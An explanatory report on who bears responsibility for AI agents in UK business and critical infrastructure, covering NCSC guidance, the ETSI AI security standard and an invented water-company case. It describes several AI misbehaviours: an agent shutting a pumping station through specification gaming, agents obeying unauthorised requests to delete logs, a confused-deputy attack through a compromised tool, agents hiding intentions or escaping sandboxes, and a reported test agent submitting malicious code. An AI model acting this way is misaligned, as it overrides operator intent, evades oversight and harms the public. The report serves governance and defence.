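# Who is responsible for AI agents in UK critical infrastructure and business

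## The parties, the terms and a worked example

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools, accounts or machinery without a person approving each step. Banks, other financial firms and some public bodies in the UK already use agents. Their use is also spreading to critical national infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm the country, such as power, water, transport, health and finance.

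An agent can pay an invoice, delete a record or stop a pump without anyone ordering that specific action. If harm follows, any of four parties might be responsible: the business that deployed the agent, the contractor that connected it to the business's systems, the company that sold it, or the company that trained the underlying model. UK law has no single rule for choosing among them. The answer depends on the sector, the contracts, the part of the UK and the kind of responsibility in question.

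### What an AI agent is

A chatbot uses a large language model to produce text, and a person decides what to do with the text. An agent usually runs on the same kind of model, but the software around the model turns its output into action. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes the parts of an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance with cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand and with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security authority and part of GCHQ.

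Tools are the other software an agent can use, such as an email account, a database or the control system of a machine. Permissions set what it may do with each tool, and the important distinction is often whether it may change a record or only read it. Memory holds earlier instructions, actions and results. Planning is how the agent uses these to pursue a goal. Someone gives it a goal, such as "minimise downtime for this server", and the model breaks the goal into steps, takes one, checks the result and picks the next. Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. The insurer Allianz has automated food spoilage claims with seven specialised agents that work together on a single claim.

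Ordinary automation has also acted without approval for decades, as when a timer starts a pump at 2 a.m. But somebody wrote the timer's rule, and anyone who objects to the result can find the rule and its author. With an agent, somebody sets the goal and the model selects the steps. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different days, because the model's output has a random element and the surrounding data changes. So there may be nobody who chose the particular action that caused the damage.

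Official definitions of an AI agent differ. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), in *Integrated Agents*, separates AI agents from traditional automation tools, which mostly contain no AI, and from "agent interfaces", which let staff without technical training set up an automated process by describing it in plain language. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, uses a broader definition. In its *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper and not a statement of policy, a system without a language model can count as an agent if it takes in data, makes decisions and carries them out. A pump-scheduling program built on older techniques might therefore qualify, though it would fall outside the main focus of the cyber agencies' guidance.

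How much a person supervises an agent is separate from how the software works. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the actions. The DRCF uses a finer scale of five levels. It runs from a "tool", which does only what a user asks in the moment, through an "assistant", which proposes steps for the user to carry out, to an "autonomous actor", which manages its own resources. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most practical deployments at the assistant level or the next level up, where an agent completes a limited job, such as an expense claim, once somebody authorises it.

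### How far UK organisations use agents

Most of the good figures cover AI in general rather than agents. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade surveyed 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 for *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*. The share using AI had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32% (Ingham, 2026, *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*). The first wave of the same research, DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, gives an economy-wide figure for agents, based on interviews from February to May 2025. It found that 7% of the businesses that used AI used agentic AI. That is about 1% of all businesses, and it is very probably far too low by now. The sample also left out public administration, health and firms with fewer than five employees.

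The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023, and that only a tenth of those used it extensively. Its list of technologies has no separate entry for agents. Another ONS survey found that 55% of employees use AI for work or education. Some of the gap arises because the two surveys measure different things, but the ONS thinks some of it may reflect staff using AI tools independently. Such use would be a problem for any rule that makes a business responsible for its agents, because the business cannot supervise agents it does not know about.

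The evidence for finance is much better. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received responses from 196 firms. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), 80% were already deploying agents, and 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Most of the agents recommended actions that people then decided on and carried out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments.

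Those percentages are based on 105 full responses, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, and describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. That makes 80% 84 firms and 2% about two. The 80% also overstates how many firms let software act without approval, because it includes "agents" that only recommend, which are closer to the DRCF's assistant.

*The Mills Review* (FCA, July 2026) describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The Bank of England's chief technology officer said in Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* that the Bank has 2,000 agents across 5,800 employees and expects to have 5,000.

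Outside finance, there is little good information on AI in UK infrastructure. RAND Europe, in *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure*, reports that energy and water companies use AI for predictive maintenance, monitoring, demand forecasting and operational decisions. It also reports limited information about where they have deployed it and how far they depend on it. RAND Europe and the UK's AI Security Institute are building a way to monitor this. Nobody can say with confidence how many British pumps or substations an agent can switch off until this or similar work produces figures.

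Businesses' precautions seem to lag behind their use of AI. The *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and only 24% of those had cyber security measures in place for its risks.

### Developer, vendor, integrator and deploying business

Four roles recur in an agent's supply chain. The developer trains the AI model or designs the agent. The vendor sells or licenses the agent or the model. The integrator connects the agent to a customer's systems, data and permissions. The deploying business, which may be a public body, uses the agent for its own purposes.

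These are roles, and one organisation can hold several. A company that trains a model and sells access to it is both developer and vendor. A software house that designs an agent around somebody else's model, sells it and installs it is the agent's developer, vendor and integrator. The Competition and Markets Authority is both developer and deploying organisation for the agents it built to detect drip pricing, where a seller adds charges as the customer moves through a purchase. A clerk who sets up an agent through the agent interfaces that DSIT describes does some of a developer's work on the employer's behalf, perhaps without the employer noticing.

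DSIT found in 2025 that few businesses developed AI in-house, and third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that financial firms rate as highly material. The deploying business therefore often depends on choices that it did not make and cannot inspect. The DRCF borrows the phrase "many hands problem" to describe how accountability breaks up among the companies in the supply chain. It suggests that model providers could build tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, that system providers could adapt these to the setting, and that deployers could run the oversight. Each layer relies on the one before it, so a deployer cannot use an emergency shutdown function unless someone has built one.

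The meaning of "operator" varies between sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors address "developers, vendors and operators", using "operators" to mean the organisations that run agents. The DRCF uses "operator" for one of its five levels of autonomy, where it refers to the software. RAND Europe uses it for infrastructure companies. UK network security law gives certain energy, water, transport and other companies the legal status of "operator of an essential service" because of the service they provide, whether or not they own any AI. The UK's AI cyber security standard gives a "System Operator" a defined list of duties.

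It is clearest to use "operator" for whoever runs an agent day to day and "operator of an essential service" for the legal status, because the two can be different companies. If a water company pays a contractor to run its agent, the contractor is the agent's operator, while the water company remains the operator of an essential service.

### The water company: an invented example

The following case is invented. A water company in England buys a maintenance-scheduling agent from an integrator, which built it on a vendor's model. The agent can change pump schedules and customer records. One night it shuts a pumping station to meet its goal of efficiency, causing a loss of £4 million. The loss falls partly on the water company, which has to pay for repairs and emergency supplies, and partly on its customers, including businesses that have to close.

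| Party | Roles it holds | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Vendor; developer of the model | Trained the model and licensed it to the integrator |
| Integrator | Integrator; developer of the agent | Designed the agent and connected it to the pump and customer systems |
| Water company | Deploying business; operator of the agent; operator of an essential service | Chose the efficiency goal, accepted the permissions and ran the agent |

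The agent had permission to change the schedule, and the change served its goal. Nobody broke into the system, no component failed in the ordinary sense, and no employee ordered the shutdown or saw it coming. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the same pattern in an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require a reboot. This is called specification gaming, where an agent achieves the goal as written but defeats its purpose.

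Each party has an argument in its defence. The vendor sold a general-purpose model and did not know about the pumping station. The integrator delivered what the water company ordered, and the company accepted the permissions. The water company relied on a specialist and had no way to examine the model.

### Four questions inside "who is responsible?"

Someone who asks who is responsible for that night may want to know any of four things, and the answers can name different companies.

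One question is who had to take precautions before the event, such as narrowing the agent's access, testing how it pursued its goal, or requiring a person to approve any shutdown. Several parties can owe these duties at once, and a party can breach them even if nothing goes wrong.

Accountability is the duty to explain to a regulator, a board or the public what happened. Regulators and customers will expect the water company to explain, but others may hold the evidence. The integrator may have the record of the agent's actions, and only the vendor may know whether the model changed the week before. Sub-agents scatter the evidence further. In an example from the cyber agencies, planning, retrieval and execution agents each contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs make it hard to tell which design choice caused the error.

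Who must pay the £4 million depends mostly on contracts and the law of negligence. The water company might compensate its customers and then claim against the integrator, or an insurer might bear the cost. Although a contract can shift the cost from one party to another, it usually cannot transfer a duty that a statute places on a named kind of company.

Finally, a party can be punished only if it has broken a rule. A regulator may be able to fine a company for weak security even if nobody lost money, and a company may pay for a whole loss without having broken any regulatory rule. Lawyers use "liability" for both paying compensation and facing a penalty, which is one reason people confuse the two.

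None of the four answers can be "the agent", because an AI system has no legal personality in any part of the UK. It cannot own property, owe a duty, enter a contract on its own account, or be a defendant. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a machine could not be an "inventor" under the Patents Act 1977, because the Act requires a natural person. Some reformers have considered giving AI systems legal personality, but under the current rule only people and organisations can be held responsible. The word "agent" can mislead, since in law an agent is a person with authority to act for another. The DRCF takes the same view in regulation, that an organisation's responsibility for complying with the law does not change, however autonomous the system is.

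The UK has no general AI statute. Successive governments have left AI to existing regulators, each applying its own powers in its own sector, and the regulators have not pressed to change this. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told the Treasury Committee on 13 October 2026 that the FCA's priority was to use its existing powers, Legal 500 reports. Data protection and financial services rules apply across the UK, but England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland have separate systems of private law, which decides most questions of compensation. The water company's dispute could therefore go differently if the pumping station were outside Glasgow. There is also a growing body of voluntary guidance, which is not binding by itself, but a court or regulator may look to it when deciding what a careful organisation would have done.

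## What the National Cyber Security Centre tells operators of AI agents

The NCSC issued three documents on how to control AI agents between May and August 2026. It wrote the first, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, with five agencies from four other countries, and this appeared on 1 May. The NCSC followed it with its own summary on 15 May and interim advice on 20 August. The advice applies across the UK, as the NCSC's remit does, but none of it is law.

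The three documents put most of the responsibility on the organisation that runs an agent, and especially on whoever decides how much the agent may do. They are less clear about who is responsible when several companies share that work. They also leave the person assigned to watch the agent at risk of blame.

### The joint guidance: five groups of risk

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors sort the risks of agents into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario. Privilege risks, one of the five, come from giving an agent more access than its task needs. In the scenario, an organisation gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The agencies call this a "confused deputy", where someone with little access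 manipulates an agent that has a lot. The audit logs look normal because they record a trusted agent acting within its permissions.

Design and configuration risks come from how a system is set up. For example, a customer support agent might check its permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after an attacker has taken control of another company's scheduling component.

Behaviour risks include specification gaming, which closed the pumping station in the hypothetical example, and obeying unauthorised requests. If someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent may delete the logs even though that person has no authority over them.

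Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools. A small flaw in how agents divide a task can make them hand it back and forth until the system runs short of capacity. Some agents may then treat other agents' invented outputs as fact.

Accountability risk is the difficulty of finding out afterwards why an agent acted. In the agencies' example of the wrong payment, the retrieval agent might fetch a supplier's old bank details, the planning agent might assume they are current, and the execution agent would then pay. Each agent does its narrow job, and no single step is obviously the mistake.

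Investigators could not rely on rerunning the task to reproduce the error. An agent may have created sub-agents that the operator never saw, and tools may have acted outside the monitoring system's coverage. Keeping more logs only partly solves this. The agencies warn that agents produce very large logs, often repetitive and loosely structured, from which it is hard to extract anything useful.

Unlike the other four, this group describes what happens after the harm. It also makes the others worse, because a business that cannot show which component failed will struggle to prove to a regulator that it took care, or to prove a claim against its supplier. The remedies need to be in place before any harm occurs. The agencies recommend logging by default, keeping a single audit record for exchanges between agents, and denying agents write access to the logs. If an agent asks to delete a log, the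 system should hold the request until a person has reviewed it.

### Developers, vendors, operators and the missing integrator

The agencies divide their recommendations into four parts and label each with its audience.

| Part | Main audience | Who else may use it | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing | Developers | Vendors and operators, when sourcing agents | Points where a person can interrupt or approve; a separate identity for each agent |
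| Developing | Developers and vendors | Operators, when choosing agents | Adversarial testing; logging by default; checks on third-party components |
| Deploying | Vendors and operators | Developers, to make sure their agents can support these practices | Threat modelling; phased introduction; a policy on legal accountability |
| Operating | Vendors and operators | Developers, for the same reason | Continuous monitoring; human approval for high-impact actions; tight privileges |

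Vendors are a main audience for three of the four parts of the guidance, so the agencies expect a vendor's work to continue after the sale. But they do not divide the tasks within each part between vendors and operators. For instance, they say both should monitor a working agent, but not which is at fault if neither does.

The guidance does not name integrators as an audience, but the agencies say they wrote it for organisations that design, develop, deploy and operate agents, so it covers integrators through the work they do. The water company's integrator designed the agent and sold it, so the advice to developers and the advice to vendors are both relevant. It is less clear which advice is relevant to an integrator that connects somebody else's agent to a customer's systems.

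This omission is awkward because many of the risks on the agencies' list arise during integration, when someone has to choose the permissions, vet the third-party components and separate one agent's environment from another's. In the customer support scenario, a single "organisation" does all of this. When a contractor is involved, the customer and the contractor can each read the advice as meant for the other. It would be sensible for an integrator to follow the advice for developers on anything it builds and the advice for vendors on anything it installs, and to agree in writing with the customer who does the rest.

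The August advice fits integrators better. The accountancy body ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* describes its audience as the system designers and operators responsible for building the environments in which agents work. Much of an integrator's job fits that description, even if the contract calls it something else.

The joint guidance covers legal responsibility in one line of a list of governance measures, mainly for vendors and operators: "Define legal accountability and risk ownership for agentic AI systems in policies". The agencies do not explain the line or suggest what the policies should contain.

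The water company could name its operations director in a policy as the owner of the pump-scheduling agent's risk, which would settle who explains the shutdown to the board. But the policy would not determine who pays the £4 million, because it would not bind the company's suppliers, its customers or a court. The agencies also tell operators to assign responsibility for errors clearly, again without saying to whom. In their disclaimer, they describe the guide as general material, not legal advice, and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

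### The May summary: four decisions and five jobs

The NCSC's summary, which New Business republished, is much shorter and more direct about people. Under the heading "Insist on human accountability", the NCSC lists four things for which humans remain accountable even though a system took the action:

- the decision to deploy the agent
- the access it received
- the safeguards around it
- the consequences of its operation.

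Three of the four are choices made before the agent does anything. Approving the particular action that caused the harm is not on the list, which is sensible because with many agents nobody approved it. The fourth item is broader. It stops an organisation from arguing that nobody is responsible for the result because its choices were reasonable. The summary does not specify whether "humans" means the individuals who made the choices or the organisation that employs them, which matters a great deal to those individuals.

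The NCSC also wants an organisation to be clear, before it connects an agent to real systems or data, about who owns the agent, who approves its access, who monitors its behaviour, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. These people should be "empowered and incentivised to intervene if necessary".

"Incentivised" is the harder of the two requirements to meet. An engineer with a stop button may still hesitate to press it if the company praises staff for keeping the system running and questions them whenever they interrupt it. To follow the advice, an organisation would have to tell its staff that a mistaken shutdown of the agent will not count against them.

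The NCSC does not require a different person for each of the five roles, or specify how senior they should be or which company should employ them. The agent's owner and the person who approved its access would presumably work for the water company. The integrator might employ the person who watches the agent, and stopping it might need the vendor's help. The water company could therefore have someone named for every role and still have nobody on its own staff who knew how to turn the agent off.

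In its summary, the NCSC also says that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does. "Understand" probably means knowing what the agent did and could do, rather than how the model arrived at it. A literal reading would rule out many agents now in use, because the NCSC itself describes the workings of frontier AI systems as notoriously hard to interpret. For baseline security requirements, the NCSC refers readers to ETSI EN 304 223, the AI cyber security standard.

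### The August advice: controls for agents with real autonomy

The NCSC issued its third document after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* links the warning to one of these, a government-backed safety assessment in July. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* says the advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for agents with significant autonomy.

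The NCSC wants an organisation to first decide how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk it will accept. That decision determines the controls and the role people play. With a human in the loop, an engineer at the water company would see a proposed shutdown and approve or refuse it. With a human on the loop, the engineer would watch the schedule change on a screen and could reverse it. With a human out of the loop, no engineer would oversee the change, and the company might learn of the shutdown only when customers reported it.

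An organisation can set different levels of human review for different actions by the same agent. The water company could let the agent rearrange maintenance visits without review but require approval before it stops a pump. The joint guidance supports this approach. The agencies tell operators to classify an agent's actions by likely impact and reversibility, and to require human approval for those where a mistake would have serious consequences. They add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

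Turner reports that, for higher-risk uses, the NCSC recommends combining human oversight with technical controls and naming the individuals or groups responsible for what the agent does. Allowing a group to be responsible weakens the second recommendation a little because, although a team may share night shifts sensibly, each member may assume that a colleague is watching.

The NCSC wants every agent to have its own identity, distinct from those of human users and other systems, because naming a person as responsible for an agent does little good unless the records show what the agent did. If an agent logged in through an employee's account, which many organisations would find easier, and then shut a pumping station, the log would list the employee as having done it. The company would then have to work out whether that was true. If the agent had its own identity, the company could at least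 see from the log that the agent shut the station.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and logged-in sessions that let an agent into other systems. The NCSC advises giving them the shortest workable lifetime, so that a stolen key soon stops working and an agent does not keep access long after finishing a job. An organisation can also route the agent's requests through a proxy, a program that adds the credential to each request, so that the agent never holds it.

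The NCSC advises always running agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and machines a program can reach. It sets out four levels of network restriction, from no restriction to no outside connection, with the model running on the organisation's own machines. It advises refusing connections by default and permitting only the necessary ones. It also warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on them.

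The strictest level is of limited use to the water company because its agent has to reach the pumps to do its job. A sandbox could stop the agent from sending customer records to a stranger, but not from sending a harmful command to a pump it has permission to control. To prevent that, the company would need a limit on the command itself, such as a rule in the pump's control system that keeps a minimum number of pumps running.

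The logs should include the agent's transcripts as well as records of access and network traffic from the surrounding environment. Staff should be able to read the logs as events happen and afterwards, and where possible nobody should be able to alter them. The independent records matter because an agent's account of its actions can be wrong. The joint guidance warns that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their intentions.

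The NCSC also wants security teams to treat an agent's activity much as they treat a user's. Harshil Parikh of Checkmarx, a security software company, said in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that nobody budgets for this, and compared deploying an agent to "onboarding a user who works nights and weekends and never asks permission". Checkmarx has an interest in larger security budgets, but the comparison is a good one, and the water company's agent did act at night. The NCSC suggests that organisations might first run experiments in office hours, when more people are available to watch, and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

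If an agent contacts other companies' systems, the NCSC wants those companies to be able to tell where it came from. This recommendation is unusual because it protects people who have no connection with the operator. The operator can use internet addresses that others can trace back to it, or add identifying information to outgoing messages. Anyone who finds the agent in their systems, or is harmed by it, would then know whom to contact, though this does not decide who is legally responsible.

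Finally, an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" at once. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so the NCSC recommends controls that also cut its network access and its connection to the model. These controls would stop the agent but would not restart the pumps, so the water company would also need staff who could run the station by hand and a quick way to restore the previous schedule.

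The NCSC said in August that it was working with partners on formal guidance to replace the interim advice. That guidance does not appear to have been published by late November 2026. On 18 November, Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment* described the August document as interim guidance and mentioned no successor. The NCSC did publish new advice on 24 November, but it concerns defence against attackers who use agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

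### Advice without penalties

The NCSC is not a regulator and cannot fine an organisation for ignoring its advice. An operator could leave all five roles empty and give its agent an administrator's password without breaking any rule in these documents, although it might well break a rule elsewhere. If a court or regulator looks to the advice, the specific parts will be the most useful, because it is easier to check whether an operator followed "Each agent should have its own identity" than "Maintain meaningful oversight".

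Commercial pressure may lead some operators to follow the advice sooner. Biometric Update reports that FIOR, a UK company founded in 2025, sells a gateway that checks an agent's identity and permissions before the agent acts, and enforces controls that match those in the August advice. The security firm NCC Group evaluated 72 claims about the product using an NCSC assurance method and found none unmet, with one area of doubt. A supplier can therefore build many of the controls into a product, but a customer who buys it may still not have given the right person authority to use it.

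### "Low-risk tasks" in high-risk places

The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their introduction also acknowledges that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work. The two statements can be consistent, since a water company has many low-risk tasks, such as drafting reports or sorting maintenance requests, and an agent that does only those would comply.

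But the agencies do not keep to their own limit of low-risk work. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a person approve actions with high stakes. They also discuss system resets and the deletion of critical records. The August advice goes further, since the NCSC wrote it mainly for people who give agents significant autonomy.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies know many organisations will ignore the limit and would rather they took some precautions. That is a reasonable position for a security agency, but it makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose the water company had applied every control in the August advice and its agent had still shut the station. The company could claim to have followed the NCSC's advice on autonomous agents. A critic could answer that, under the May guidance, the agent should never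 have controlled a pump. Both would be right, and the formal guidance ought to resolve the conflict.

In September the NCSC offered a more precise way to think about risk in *One does not simply defend agentically*, in which its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, considers the narrower question of which cyber defence tasks an organisation can safely hand to AI. Attackers get a clear signal when an attack works and lose little when one fails. Defenders act on live systems, where a patch might disable staff's remote access or a new firewall rule might break part of the business. According to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

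The accompanying framework lists five factors for judging the risk of automating an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the lowest-risk actions are often those that advise a person instead of changing a system. An agent that summarises reports of new threats for an analyst is a good place to start, unlike one that rewrites firewall rules by itself.

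The NCSC designed the framework for cyber defence, but its five factors suit the pumping station well. They apply to each action the agent takes, whereas a company deciding whether something is a "low-risk task" may go by the task's name, and "maintenance scheduling" sounds harmless. Shutting a station affects many customers and a critical service, and it is hard to predict when the agent will do it. Reversibility is easy to misjudge, because an engineer can restart a pump quickly but a business that closed for the day cannot recover the lost trade. The company might have let the agent propose shutdowns and left the decision to a person.

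Human approval is too slow for some actions. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper on agentic AI, gives the example of a smart grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. This example supports automation more than it supports agents, because electricity networks have long used protective equipment that disconnects a faulty line by a fixed rule, which engineers wrote and tested in advance. If an action is too fast for a person to approve, there is a strong case for making it predictable enough that someone can approve the rule beforehand.

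Chismon seems to want something similar. ITPro reports a call for research into how to prove deterministically that supposedly low-risk actions really are low-risk. The answer will affect the government's own plans. Martin reports that the NCSC is building Cyber Shield, which would use agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical national infrastructure. Chismon accepts that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defence safe enough to deploy.

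### The person watching the agent

The NCSC holds people accountable for agents, but it also warns that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review. A person monitoring an agent could therefore be blamed for actions they had little chance to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a situation they did not understand.

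In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. Prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

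The driver in that case was plainly careless, which is partly why the problem is hard. People who supervise reliable automation stop paying attention, and their employers can foresee it. Suppose a water company names a night engineer as the agent's monitor, and the agent makes 300 sound schedule changes a night. When the engineer misses a bad one after that, the failure will be real, and the company will have a document naming the engineer as monitor and a log showing that the change appeared on the engineer's screen. Requiring the engineer to approve each change might not help much, because someone who has approved 300 good proposals is likely to approve the next one without reading it closely.

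Research on human oversight partly supports this worry. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Green also argued that the policies can make faulty systems look acceptable because a person is nominally in charge. Much of the evidence came from officials who were given one algorithmic recommendation at a time, whereas a person overseeing an agent has to read more in less time.

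The July incident offers some direct evidence about human monitoring of agents. Monitoring software at the AI Security Institute (AISI) flagged suspicious network traffic, and staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, then stopped all the related tests. By the time they looked, the agent had already submitted a malicious code change to a public software project. Human monitoring limited what happened next but did not prevent this first act, even though the staff were specialists running a test. It would be unwise to expect better from one engineer on a night shift.

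The NCSC's four items contain most of a good reply to the crumple zone objection. If accountability attaches to the decisions to deploy the agent, grant its access and choose its safeguards, then the agent's speed does not matter, because people made those decisions in meetings over weeks and had time to think. *When AI goes rogue*, by the consultancy Forvis Mazars, similarly argues that an agent's reach depends on its connections, tools, identities and permissions, and that the useful questions after an incident concern how people configured and controlled it. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable goes further in TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, calling the label "rogue" a dangerous way to deflect blame.

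This reply is right about where accountability should lie. An organisation that lets an agent stop a pump without approval has accepted that the agent may stop one at a bad time. The night engineer did not make that choice. A fair inquiry would judge the engineer only on what a person in that job could have noticed and done with the time, information and authority available.

The NCSC's documents do not guarantee a fair inquiry, though. They tell organisations to name the people responsible, but do not tell them to record why someone approved the agent's access or what risks that person knew about. They also do not stop a company from giving all five roles to one junior employee. Earlier decisions are also easier to overlook than a missed alert, because the evidence may be in old emails and the people involved may have left.

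The reply is also weaker when several companies are involved. The integrator may have proposed the permissions, and the water company may have accepted them without understanding what they allowed. The water company's records do not show the vendor's training choices, which affected how the agent interpreted "efficiency". The NCSC advises against relying solely on the safeguards built into a model, so a business that deploys an agent could not easily excuse itself by saying that those safeguards had failed. But this advice does not excuse a developer whose safeguards were poor, and the NCSC does not say how the business and the developer should share the blame.

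## How the AI cyber security standard divides duties between developers and system operators

The NCSC does not specify how a business and its suppliers should share the work of securing an agent, but it refers them to ETSI EN 304 223, a standard that assigns most requirements to specific roles. The two main roles are Developer and System Operator. The standard has no integrator role, so an integrator has to work out whether it is a Developer, a System Operator or, as is often the case, both.

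### From a UK code to a European standard

The standard began as the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary document that followed a consultation in which 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The government intended from the start to turn the code into an international standard, and took it to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which issued it as a technical specification in April 2025. Feedback then came through the national standards bodies of more than 30 European countries, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). In December 2025 the specification became a full European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. This process did not make the standard law in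 any part of the UK.

The Code and the standard are nearly identical. Both contain 13 principles, which cover an AI system's life from design to disposal, and each principle contains several provisions. A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation. Both documents are voluntary, but a company that claims to follow them has to meet every requirement that applies to it. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a companion document with worked examples, assumes that organisations will also follow a recommendation unless it is inappropriate for them, perhaps because of the type of model they use.

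### The five roles

A Developer is any business, organisation or individual "responsible for creating or adapting an AI model and/or system". This covers both the company that trains a model and the software company that builds an agent on it.

Under ETSI's European standard, a System Operator is an organisation responsible for deploying an AI model and system in its own infrastructure, for the system's "ongoing maintenance", or both. ETSI expressly includes businesses that embed or deploy AI for other organisations under contract, so most integrators count as System Operators. The definition in the government's Code omits maintenance. A contractor that only maintains an agent somebody else installed could therefore argue that it is not a System Operator under the Code, but that argument would fail under the European standard.

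A Data Custodian "controls data permissions and the integrity of data" that an AI system needs, or sets the policies for using that data. A system may have several Data Custodians. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.

The last role, Affected Entities, covers people and technologies "not directly affected by AI systems" or by decisions based on their output. A household that loses its water because an agent stopped a pump is directly affected and is not an End-user, so on a literal reading it has no role. ETSI presumably meant to include people affected by a system they don't use. The wording has few consequences, because the only provision about Affected Entities is a recommendation that Developers and System Operators support them during and after a cyber security incident.

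An organisation that holds more than one role takes on the duties of each. A bank that builds an agent and deploys it internally is both Developer and System Operator, so it has to keep a Developer's audit trail of the design and a System Operator's logs of what the agent does.

Two organisations can also hold the same role for the same agent. The ETSI standard indicates which roles are primarily responsible for most of its principles, but it has no rule for dividing a duty between two System Operators.

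### The duties that matter most for agents

| Subject | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Developers and System Operators give the system only the access it needs and assess the risk | None |
| Threat modelling | Developers and System Operators analyse threats, and do so again when a setting changes; System Operators apply controls | Both review their threat models regularly and cover attacks specific to AI |
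| Human responsibility | If oversight is a risk control, Developers and/or System Operators build and maintain technical measures to make it work | Developers and/or System Operators make human oversight possible; Developers make outputs easy to assess |
| Asset tracking | Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians keep an inventory and control versions; System Operators plan for recovery from attacks on AI | System Operators make sure they can restore a known good state |
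| Supply chain | Developers and System Operators check external components and providers, and re-run evaluations on released models | Both make sure their providers follow the standard |
| Documentation | Developers keep an audit trail covering design, models, datasets and prompts | Developers share design documents with System Operators and log changes to prompts |
| Communication | System Operators tell End-users about limitations and likely failures; outside Developers supply the information | Developers and System Operators support people after an incident |
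| Testing | Developers test before release; System Operators test before deployment, with Developers' support | Both use independent security testers; Developers share their results |
| Updates | Developers supply security updates where possible; System Operators pass them on and warn End-users before updating a model | Developers retest after major updates and help System Operators evaluate changes |
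| Monitoring | System Operators log system and user actions | System Operators analyse the logs; both roles monitor performance over time |
| Disposal | Developers and System Operators involve Data Custodians and securely delete data and configuration details | None |

The requirement on permissions is probably the most important one for agents. In its guide, ETSI explains it using "agentic systems", whose actions are not fully predictable and which an attacker can manipulate. It advises organisations to consider every state the model might get into, including those nobody designed, and what would happen if the system used its connections in the wrong order. It also suggests listing all connections and permissions and asking a security specialist how much harm they could do. A specialist reviewing the water company's list would probably have asked why a maintenance scheduler needed to change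 customer records.

ETSI requires System Operators to keep logs ("shall") but only recommends that they analyse them ("should"). The water company could therefore meet the requirement by logging the agent's closure of the pumping station, even if nobody read the log until customers complained.

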